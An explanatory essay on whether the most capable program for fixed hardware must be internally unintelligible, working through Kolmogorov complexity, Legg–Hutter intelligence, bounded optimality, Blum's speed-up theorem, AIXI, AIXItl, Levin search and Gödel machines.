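# Whether the most intelligent agent on fixed hardware must be unintelligible inside

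## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Theorists have written short mathematical definitions of how an ideal agent would behave, some of which fit on a single line. By contrast, the most capable systems that engineers have built are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted. Nobody can see why a network acts as it does just by reading those numbers. This difference may result from how engineers currently build AI, or it may be unavoidable because the best program for any given computer has to be too tangled to understand.

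In a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, Cole Wyeth granted that elegant and practical specifications of intelligent behaviour exist. But he claimed that the most intelligent agent a fixed piece of hardware can run must have "completely unintelligible cognitive structures" and source code "indistinguishable from white noise", meaning that the code looks like a string of random symbols.

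That sentence contains three assertions: one about specifications, one about the internal structure of the best program, and one about how its code looks. They are compatible because a specification only states what counts as a correct result, and a program is one way of getting it. For example, the specification of sorting fits in a sentence (return the same items in ascending order), while a sorting routine tuned for a particular processor can run to hundreds of lines that only a specialist can follow. None of the three assertions implies the others, so each needs its own evidence.

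Wyeth made the claim while defending AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined and that no real computer can run. He had just conceded that direct approximations of AIXI will lose in practice to "unprincipled heuristics". He thought this an unfair criticism of AIXI because, in his view, whatever makes the most of limited hardware will look unprincipled. He did not argue for that view. His post opens with a warning that it does not give full arguments for its heresies, though he offered to bet on any that someone could properly formalise. The claim concerns only the top-scoring program, so a readable program that came within one per cent of the best score would not refute it.

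### Agents, programs and machines

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which sets out to define intelligence for machines. In its framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In the paper's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best plan is to guess one head every round. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

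A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. An agent program is the code and stored data that carry out a policy on a machine. Many different programs can produce the same policy. For example, one program for the coin game returns "one head" immediately, while another calculates a thousand digits of π, discards them, and then returns "one head". An observer who sees only the guesses could distinguish the programs only by the delay, but a person reading the code would find the first much easier to follow. Wyeth's claim is about programs, since policies have no source code.

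Fixed hardware means a given machine with a set amount of memory, a set speed, and set channels for input and output. In the comments under Wyeth's post, a reader asked what "most intelligent agent" meant, whether it required a fixed collection of tasks, and whether the channels were fixed too. Wyeth answered that the measure was "perhaps Legg-Hutter intelligence" and that the channels were fixed. He was unsure how much the agent's goal mattered, but he did not have in mind programs that are remarkably good at chess and nothing else.

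The reader then agreed with the claim with high confidence, provided that the computing budget is not ludicrously small relative to the input and output and that the goal is not trivial. Both conditions are sensible. If a machine has one button and one light and is rewarded for keeping the light on, its best program may be a single line long. The reader also found it odd that the set of environments should depend on the hardware. It depends on the hardware because an environment in this framework consists of the signals exchanged with the machine, and a machine without a camera cannot take part in an environment that sends pictures.

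### Measuring complexity and intelligence

Legg–Hutter intelligence rests on a way of measuring simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the string, $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits, and $U$ is a reference computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times. An irregular string such as 111010110000010…, continued at random, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, which makes it incompressible. Most strings are incompressible, because there are far too few short programs to describe them all. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than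 ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to a different reference computer changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can make one computer imitate another.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of this measure, wanted it for something else. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he was after a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, and complexity was an auxiliary concept. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every program that could have produced the data as a possible explanation and gives more weight to shorter ones. The basic formula, as MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* states it, is

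$$m_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is again the length of the program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The sum is the chance that a stream of coin tosses, fed into the computer as if it were code, would begin with a program that outputs $x$. To predict what comes next, the method counts programs whose output merely begins with the data so far (leaving out any that only pad a shorter one), and asks what share of their total weight goes to each possible continuation.

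Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with an intelligence-test question: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, because the numbers go up by two. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of $k$, and then gives 58. Suppose the shortest program for the even numbers takes 20 bits and the shortest for the longer formula takes 50. The even numbers then start with about a billion times more weight ($2^{30}$), so Solomonoff induction gives 10 a high probability. If the next number is 58, the even-number program is ruled out and the weight passes to programs that fit. As Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) acknowledge, nobody can compute these weights exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs eventually finish, and no general procedure can determine that.

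Legg–Hutter intelligence applies the same preference for simplicity to environments. An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $E$ is the set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the policy can expect there. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, which keeps the sum finite.

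The coin game stays within the limit if a correct guess earns ½ point in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. A player who always guesses one head can then expect ½ point in total, and one who picks at random among the three answers can expect ⅓. If a description of the game took 20 bits, the game's weight would be about one in a million, and it would add roughly half a millionth of a point to the better player's score. High scores therefore come from doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

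This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, and a higher one to a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have followed which observations and how much reward resulted. The learner usually takes the action with the best record and tries a random one 10 per cent of the time. It cannot master a game that rewards the player only for changing actions, because it does not remember its previous action. A longer memory solves this. The learner will also stay at the bottom of a playground slide, collecting a tiny reward for resting, when climbing (no reward) and then sliding down would earn more than five times as much. To avoid this, it needs to look two steps ahead. Each addition raises the score, and AIXI has the highest score possible.

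The simplicity weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A different weighting could rank a different program highest, which Wyeth's claim allows for because it is qualified with "perhaps".

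The score depends only on what an agent does, whatever the weighting. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a readable program and an unintelligible one with the same policy get the same score. If the best program has to be unintelligible, it must be because the hardware's limited memory and speed rule out every readable program that could match it.

### What a system learns and how it learns

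Wyeth offered his claim to explain why deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, uses simple learning algorithms but produces models that are, in his words, "terrifyingly complex".

The table-keeping learner is a small example of this. Its learning algorithm, the procedure for updating the table and choosing actions, takes a few lines of code. Its learned content is the table, which can grow to ten thousand entries in an environment with a thousand possible observations and ten possible actions. The same code would fill the table differently in a different environment. In a neural network, the learned content is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

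Much of the complexity in the weights comes from outside the training algorithm. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, the data and a record of any random choices are enough to rebuild the weights, so the shortest description of the weights cannot be much longer than those three combined. A short training program can therefore produce a complex model only if the data or the random choices are complex.

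"Source code" in Wyeth's claim has to include this stored content. If it meant only the lines a programmer types to run a neural network, the comparison with white noise would fail for every network in use, because other programmers can read those lines. Even with the stored content included, trained networks are weak evidence for the claim. Training finds a network that performs well, but nobody has shown that it finds the best program its hardware could run. Today's models could be complex because of the way engineers search for them.

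Wyeth nevertheless drew a practical conclusion, calling mechanistic interpretability "a doomed research program". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the field as the effort to explain the mechanisms by which a model works. Whether this effort can succeed depends on what would count as understanding a mechanism, which Wyeth did not specify.

### Four senses of "unintelligible"

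In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated several meanings of the word and concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify which one it uses. Claims of unintelligibility should do the same, since "unintelligible" can mean at least four things.

A program can be too large for a person to grasp as a whole. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a balanced tree has a million possible end points, each prediction takes about 20 questions, which a person could follow by hand, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore distinguishes the size of a model from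 the work involved in using it. He also denies that decision trees, lists of rules or linear models (which add up weighted inputs) are interpretable by nature, because a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A program can look random, just as the bytes of a compressed text file look much like noise even though the right software can turn them back into readable prose. "Indistinguishable from white noise" could mean that the code is incompressible, or only that the tests people have tried find no pattern in it. Legg and Hutter point out that a sequence can pass every test applied so far and still contain some deeper regularity, so passing the tests does not establish incompressibility.

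A program can be too hard to analyse even when every line is clear. For example, a program could try whole numbers in turn, looking for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, all above zero and with $n$ greater than 2, such that $a^n + b^n = c^n$, and stop if it finds them. A schoolchild could check any step, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the program never stops.

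Lipton points out that researchers can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution. For deep learning, he wrote in 2016, researchers did not understand how the training procedures worked and could not guarantee in advance that the procedures would succeed on a new problem. So the learning algorithms that Wyeth calls simple are simple in the sense of being short, but they were opaque by Lipton's standard.

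Finally, a program can rely on concepts that people lack. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one question in a medical decision tree asks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Image classifiers probably don't meet this definition. Researchers could make these networks mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that no person could see, which suggests that the networks respond to properties that people neither notice nor have words for. Even a parameter with a familiar label can be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, so a reader who treats that weight as the effect of vaccination may be wrong.

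Lipton also discusses explanations given after the fact that don't show how a system works inside, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases. People explain themselves this way, and he notes that humans have none of the kinds of transparency he describes. A system could give useful explanations like these and still have exactly the inner workings that Wyeth describes.

Something can be unintelligible in some of the four senses and entirely intelligible in the others. One example is a telephone directory for a city of a million subscribers, with seven-digit numbers assigned at random. Software can compress the repeated surnames and the alphabetical order, but the numbers alone carry about 23 million bits that cannot be compressed, and the whole directory is far too large to memorise. Yet every entry is clear, looking one up is easy, and the only concepts involved are names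 and numbers. The Fermat program is the reverse case, because it fits on an index card but mathematicians could not work out for centuries what it would do.

A proof that the best program is incompressible would therefore support Wyeth's comparison with white noise, but it would not show that the program's structure is unintelligible. The program might be a short, readable procedure attached to an enormous store of plain facts.

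## Is there a single most intelligent agent for a given machine?

Wyeth's claim assumes that programs for a given machine can be ranked, with one at the top. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives a definition that makes this assumption precise. AI researchers had often aimed for programs that would eventually reach the right decision. Russell and Subramanian objected that such a chess program might choose the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long. They proposed judging a program by what happens when a particular machine runs it, including the consequences of every delay.

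In their definition, a machine $M$ can run a set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$. The designer picks a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$, gives each environment a probability, and picks a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ of a program $l$ is the utility the designer can expect when $M$ runs it. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in the set has a higher value:

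$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Legg–Hutter intelligence fits this template, with total reward as the utility and simplicity weights in place of the probabilities. On that reading, Wyeth's "most intelligent agent" is a bounded-optimal program for the given hardware.

At each time step, the machine carries out a limited number of the program's instructions and then acts. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A program stuck in an endless loop therefore still gets a score, though usually a poor one.

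### Why a finite machine has a best score

A toy machine with 16 bits of program memory can hold any one of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ different programs. Someone could calculate each program's expected winnings over a thousand rounds of the coin-guessing game, which would take about 18 hours at one program per second. The list of results is finite, so it has a highest score, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal for the game.

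A larger memory makes it infeasible to test every program, but the argument still holds. With 64 bits, testing every program at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. That memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected result.

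The best score exists even when nobody can calculate it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring combined bounded optimality with a universal weighting of environments. They limited the agent to a set number of computing steps per turn and a set number of bits for its code and working memory. They noted that their definition is uncomputable because the weights are uncomputable, but that the agent it picks out is an ordinary computable program.

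### An optimal mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian did find optimal programs for a much simpler job, sorting mail. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must do this before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. Its program is a list of recognition procedures to run in turn. When time runs out, the machine uses the result of the best procedure that has finished.

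They illustrate the scoring with three procedures. One takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2 (the reward its recommendation can be expected to earn), another takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The interruption is equally likely to come at any moment within 10 seconds. The value of a list is the quality of the best finished procedure, averaged over the possible moments of interruption:

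| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure alone | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

The most accurate procedure loses because it is too often unfinished when the interruption comes.

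For the mail sorter, they simulated 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with the slower ones being more accurate, plus an instant rule that rejects the letter. They proved that some optimal list runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. That still leaves $2^{40}$ lists, about a trillion, but dynamic programming finds the best one by extending the best shorter lists, without trying them all. At the most productive setting, about six letters a minute, the optimal list scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

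At the top level this program is easy to read, since it is a timetable of which network to run when. But Russell and Subramanian treated each network as a black box, and they proved the timetable optimal only among lists of the networks supplied, so the example gives little indication of what the best possible program for the sorter's chip would look like. They suspected that larger cases would be less tidy, writing that the details of optimal designs "may be rather arcane" and agreeing with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". They suggested this almost thirty years before Wyeth, but they did not prove it either.

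Strict optimality is also sensitive to trivial details. If a programmer replaces one instruction with a slightly faster equivalent, the old program may no longer be optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ has it if, for some constant $k$ and some level of complexity $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

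Here $n$ measures how complex an environment is, $V^*$ is a program's worst score in environments of that complexity, and $kM$ is a version of the machine with $k$ times the speed or memory. So the program can match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments if it runs on a better machine.

One way to build such a program is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above and a machine four times as fast, this gives an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 within three seconds. The optimal list on the original machine needs 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The recipe is short and works however the deadlines are distributed, as long as a signal announces each one. It does not refute Wyeth, because his claim holds the hardware fixed and the recipe may need four times the speed.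 (How much a readable program must give up on the same hardware is a separate matter.)

### Problems with no fastest program

Without limits on size, there may be no best program. Manuel Blum proved the speed-up theorem in 1967. For any computable amount of speed-up, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program has an alternative that is faster by at least that much on almost all inputs (Computational Complexity blog, 2005). Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, gives a version in which the faster program's running time is proportional to the logarithm of the original's. If a program takes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps on some large input, the faster one takes only some multiple of a million. That program also has a faster alternative, and so on without end.

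Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), showed that a faster computer offers no advantage on a problem of the kind described by Blum's speedup theorem. Whatever program someone runs on the fast computer, another program exists that finishes sooner on the slow one. They also showed that this is not true of every function. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) presents Blum's theorem alongside Michael Rabin's older compression theorem, which constructs functions whose difficulty a single bound does capture.

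None of this removes the best program from a finite machine. According to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the ever-faster programs form a sequence "of increasing size", so beyond some point they no longer fit in memory. "Almost all inputs" also leaves room for a finite number of exceptions, and every input short enough for the machine to store might be among them. Hutter adds that the sequence is incomputable, so nobody could write a program that lists each successive improvement. (The survey by van Emde Boas, in *Ten Years of Speedup*, covers this limitation in more detail.)

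The theorem does show why Wyeth needs the words "fixed hardware". On problems like Blum's, the best program can change each time memory increases, and the successive best programs don't approach an ultimate one. So a proof that the best program for one machine is unintelligible would not automatically apply to a larger machine.

### When the environment runs the agent

Russell and Subramanian's machine receives signals from its environment and sends back actions, but nothing in the environment can damage its memory or rewrite its program. Real computers have no such protection, so Orseau and Ring defined a version of intelligence in which the environment carries out the agent's computations.

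In this version, the designers write a starting program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits and place it in the environment. From then on, the environment determines what the agent becomes at each step, and how much computing it gets. The best starting program is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

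Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, $\rho$ is the probability that the environment will put the agent in that state given its past states, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on utility at time $t$. The formula weights each state the agent might enter by its probability and adds that state's utility to the value of everything that follows.

Orseau and Ring give an example set in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells and earns 1 point for every step on which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns that drift in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best patch is the one that keeps it intact longest on average. That may require learning about the surroundings and reacting to them. The agent may leave its original cells, and the boundary between it and the environment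 can disappear.

A best score still exists, because the number of starting programs is finite. With a 16-bit limit, for example, there are 131,070 nonempty programs. But the limit applies only to the starting program, and the agent may later grow far beyond it. An intelligible starting program could turn into something nobody can follow, so a claim about the agent's source code must specify the time it refers to. The same issue arises on ordinary hardware if the best program learns, because its memory after a year will differ from its memory at the start.

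### When several programs tie

A finite list of programs must have a highest score, but several programs may share it. In the mail-sorting table, the 5-second procedure alone ties with the list that runs the 2-second procedure first. There are 15 possible programs that run one or more of the three procedures in some order without repeating any, and seven of them score 0.25. Some of the seven behave differently if interrupted after 3 seconds, when one has a poor answer ready and another has none.

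Other ties involve programs with the same behaviour. Suppose the best program for the 16-bit machine uses only 10 bits. The six unused bits can be set in 64 ways, which gives 64 programs with the same score. If the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer used only 1 megabyte, almost all of the tied versions would have 7 megabytes of random-looking filler, and one would have 7 megabytes of zeros. A typical optimal program would then look mostly like noise for a reason unrelated to its intelligence.

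"The most intelligent agent" could therefore mean every top-scoring program or only a typical one. The filler example shows that a claim about typical top-scoring programs can be true for trivial reasons. A claim about all of them is more informative and easier to refute, since a single intelligible one would disprove it. It is also more relevant to interpretability, because an engineer who could choose among these programs would need only one that people can read.

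Whether a readable winner exists depends partly on how delay affects the score. Readable code often takes more instructions than code tuned for speed. Russell and Subramanian distinguish a fixed deadline, before which delay doesn't matter, from a steady penalty for time, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. If the deadline is at 10 seconds, a readable program that takes 9 seconds ties with a tangled one that makes the same decision in 3. Under a steady penalty, the readable program loses. Similarly, a readable program can use spare memory without lowering its score. The claim that every winner is unintelligible is therefore most plausible where extra speed and memory always improve the score.

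### How the choice of environments decides the winner

Changing the environments or their probabilities can change which programs win. Legg–Hutter intelligence includes every computable environment and weights each by its simplicity, but these weights still depend on the reference computer used to measure complexity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that scoring highest on this measure is the same as being the best policy for one particular set of prior weights.

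The choice of reference computer has a large effect on an agent's score because it determines which environments count as simple, and those few environments dominate the total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from those at or below 100.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how the choice of reference computer can favour any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a reference computer that gives this environment about 99 per cent of the weight and the usual mixture about 1 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that departs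 from the policy can now expect at most about 0.01, so doing nothing is better whenever its expected reward is higher than that.

An agent that keeps doing nothing never finds out that the threat was empty, because it receives the same signals from the punishing environment as from the usual mixture. AIXI defined with this reference computer does nothing in almost all situations. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with badly chosen weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the usual measure. They also proved that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a measure whose weights suit it.

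The result is even stronger on fixed hardware because the machine can run only a finite number of programs. A large enough weight on the punishing environment therefore makes the chosen behaviour score higher than any other. For some reference computers, the top scorer is a program that does nothing and that anyone can understand, so Wyeth's claim cannot be true for every reference computer.

Such computers are hard to rule out as unnatural. Switching between reference computers changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but even a small change can matter. In the example above, a program for the usual computer needs only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged one, but seven bits change a weight by a factor of 128. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find natural reference computers by asking how easily different computers can imitate one another, which failed because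 the calculation has no stable solution. They also consider accepting only computers that can imitate a trusted one using a short program, and be imitated by it in the same way, but then someone has to choose the trusted one.

Agents can be compared without weighting environments by ranking one above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above any other under this rule. For any agent and any rival that does better in some environment, there is a computable environment that rewards the agent forever and gives the rival nothing from the moment their choices differ.

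Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that these results stem from researchers' mistake of treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it, much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. Software does nothing until something interprets it, so a claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective. This objection is fair against calling AIXI the most intelligent agent without qualification. It is weaker against Wyeth, who fixed the hardware that interprets the program but left open the choice of reference computer that sets the weights.

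Bennett's alternative treats agent, body and environment as parts of one system. It selects the "weakest" policy that fits the known examples of a task, meaning the one compatible with the most possibilities. He proves that this policy is the most likely to be right about new cases if all tasks are equally likely. He defends equal likelihood by arguing that anything else would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal likelihood is also a choice of weights, and a designer who expects some tasks more often than others has a reason to reject it. Bennett says that his upper bound on intelligence is unattainable in practice.

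### What survives if the ranking is partly a choice

The machine, the environments, their weights and the utility function together determine which programs score highest. People who disagree about the weights can still agree on which programs score highest under each choice of weights, just as they can agree on who won a decathlon while disputing how many points the javelin should be worth.

Judging programs on specific tasks doesn't require a reference computer. The best program for tournament chess depends on the opponents and the rules, and the best one for sorting mail depends on how the letters arrive. This approach loses generality, and Wyeth had said that he did not mean programs that are good only at chess. A designer could keep some generality by listing many tasks and stating how much each one counts.

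Pure prediction also depends less on the choice of reference computer. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence generated by a program without randomness, changing the reference computer changes the bound on its errors only by a constant, because the data keep arriving whatever the predictor guesses. That constant may still be large compared with the lifetime of a real machine. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because threats about the distant future then can't influence it.

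Wyeth therefore needs to specify which machine and range of environments and weights the claim covers, and whether it applies to every program with the top score. The range must exclude rigged cases in which doing nothing wins, but not by requiring the winner to be complicated, since that would assume part of what Wyeth is trying to show.

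## Do elegant definitions of intelligence survive limits on compute, memory and time?

Wyeth granted that intelligent behaviour can be specified elegantly, and he was defending one such specification, AIXI. AIXI can be defined in one line and has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but no computer can run it. Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to derive runnable programs from it. Some of these are far too slow to use, and one learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man.

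### Reading AIXI's equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give an equation for the action that AIXI takes at time $t$. In slightly condensed notation, it is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{x_{t+m}} \Big[\sum_{k=t}^{t+m} r_k\Big]\, W, \qquad W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m}) = x_{1:t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for the reference computer $U$ and represents one way the environment might work. The symbol $x_k$ is the observation and reward that the agent receives at step $k$, and $r_k$ is the reward alone. $W$ is the weight of a sequence of observations and rewards, $x_{1:t+m}$. It is the sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every program that responds with that sequence to the agent's actions, $a_{1:t+m}$. This is Solomonoff's weighting, extended to environments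 that react to what the agent does. Programs that contradict the agent's experience so far contribute nothing.

The square brackets contain the total reward from now until $m$ steps ahead. Sums and maximums alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over what the environment might send next, and each maximum picks the best action given everything that has happened by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

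A game that Veness and colleagues used as a test shows why the alternation matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gains 10 points and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at random scores −45 points on average, and opening the door that seems safe after a single listen scores −6.5. If two listens agree, they are right about 97 per cent of the time, and opening the other door scores 6.7 on average. Listening gains no points by itself and has value only because the choice of door, a later maximum in the calculation, can depend on what the agent heard.

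AIXI has to find the rules of this game by discarding programs that don't fit its experience. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI's top score is an average in which simpler environments count for more. Other agents can therefore earn more than AIXI in some environments.

AIXI is incomputable for the same reason that Solomonoff induction is. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". A computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

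### AIXItl: trying every short program

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, searches through agent programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computing steps per turn, with both limits set by the designer. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Every turn, AIXItl runs all the programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could win by always giving an enormous estimate. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the reward they can expect under AIXI's weighting. Before its first turn, AIXItl generates every string of symbols up to a set length, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they cover.

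Hutter proved that AIXItl can justify expecting at least as much reward as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof that its reward estimates are justified. A program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate in time does not count as good by this measure. He also pointed out that switching between programs can cause trouble, just as a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through may not understand the plan.

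AIXItl's computing time per turn is of the order of $2^l \cdot t$. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is shorter than a text message, there are about $10^{301}$ candidates every turn. If every atom in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$) had been a computer testing a billion billion programs per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than $10^{116}$ programs. The proof search before the first turn would take even more computation, around $10^{3018}$ steps for proofs of 10,000 bits, which is short for a proof about a 1,000-bit program.

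AIXItl's code is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits the designer sets. This short, readable program can match every program of up to $l$ bits that has a suitable proof, provided it gets about $2^l$ times as much computing time. Wyeth's claim holds the hardware fixed, which rules out that extra time. A machine that performs a trillion steps per turn and gives each candidate program a million steps can run about a million candidates. That covers programs of up to 19 bits, which is too short for almost anything useful.

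Even with unlimited time, only the outer procedure would be readable. The program that supplied the winning action could be as tangled as Wyeth expects.

### What asymptotic guarantees leave out

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that are optimal in theory but slow in practice. Leonid Levin published the oldest, now called Levin search, in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Levin search runs every possible program in parallel, gives each program $p$ of length $l(p)$ bits a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. It therefore takes at most $2^{l(p)}$ times as long as any program $p$ that solves the problem, counting the time for checking. If a 20-bit program needs one second, Levin search needs at most about 12 days. For a 100-bit program that is equally fast,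 the limit is about $10^{30}$ seconds.

In 2002 Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by such a large number. His algorithm solves any problem that someone can specify precisely. It spends 10 per cent of its time going through proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem and have a provable limit on their running time. Another 10 per cent goes on calculating those limits for the input in question. The remaining 80 per cent goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. The total time is at most

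$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $t_p(x)$ is the provable limit on program $p$'s running time for input $x$, $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate that limit, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ are numbers that do not depend on the input. This holds for every suitable $p$, including the fastest, even if nobody has discovered it yet.

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how running time grows with input size, and ignore constants such as $c_p$. By that standard, Hutter's algorithm is only five times slower than the best program whose correctness and speed can be proved. But $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and for a 1,000-bit proof it is roughly $10^{309}$ steps. If the best program takes $n^2$ steps on an input of size $n$, $c_p$ makes up most of the running time until $n$ reaches about $10^{154}$, which is far larger than any input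 a real machine could store.

Hutter described his own work as a warning about $O$ notation, which hides such constants, and remarked that even $10^{42}$ counts as $O(1)$, the notation for a fixed amount. His example was multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, which takes about $2n^3$ steps by the standard method and $c \cdot n^{2.81}$ by a cleverer one. He wrote that nobody used the cleverer method because $c$ was so large that the standard one was faster at every practical size. The later paper *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a bound with no visible exponential factor, but it also uses $O$ notation.

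Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to remove the waste by letting the program rewrite itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that starts with an ordinary learning program and a program that searches for proofs. The system's axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, what the designer knows about the environment, and its own code. The system rewrites its code when it finds a proof that the change would bring more reward than leaving the code alone. Since it could find a better rewrite later, the proof must also show that waiting would bring less reward. Unlike Levin search and Hutter's algorithm, the system can replace any part of itself, including the proof search.

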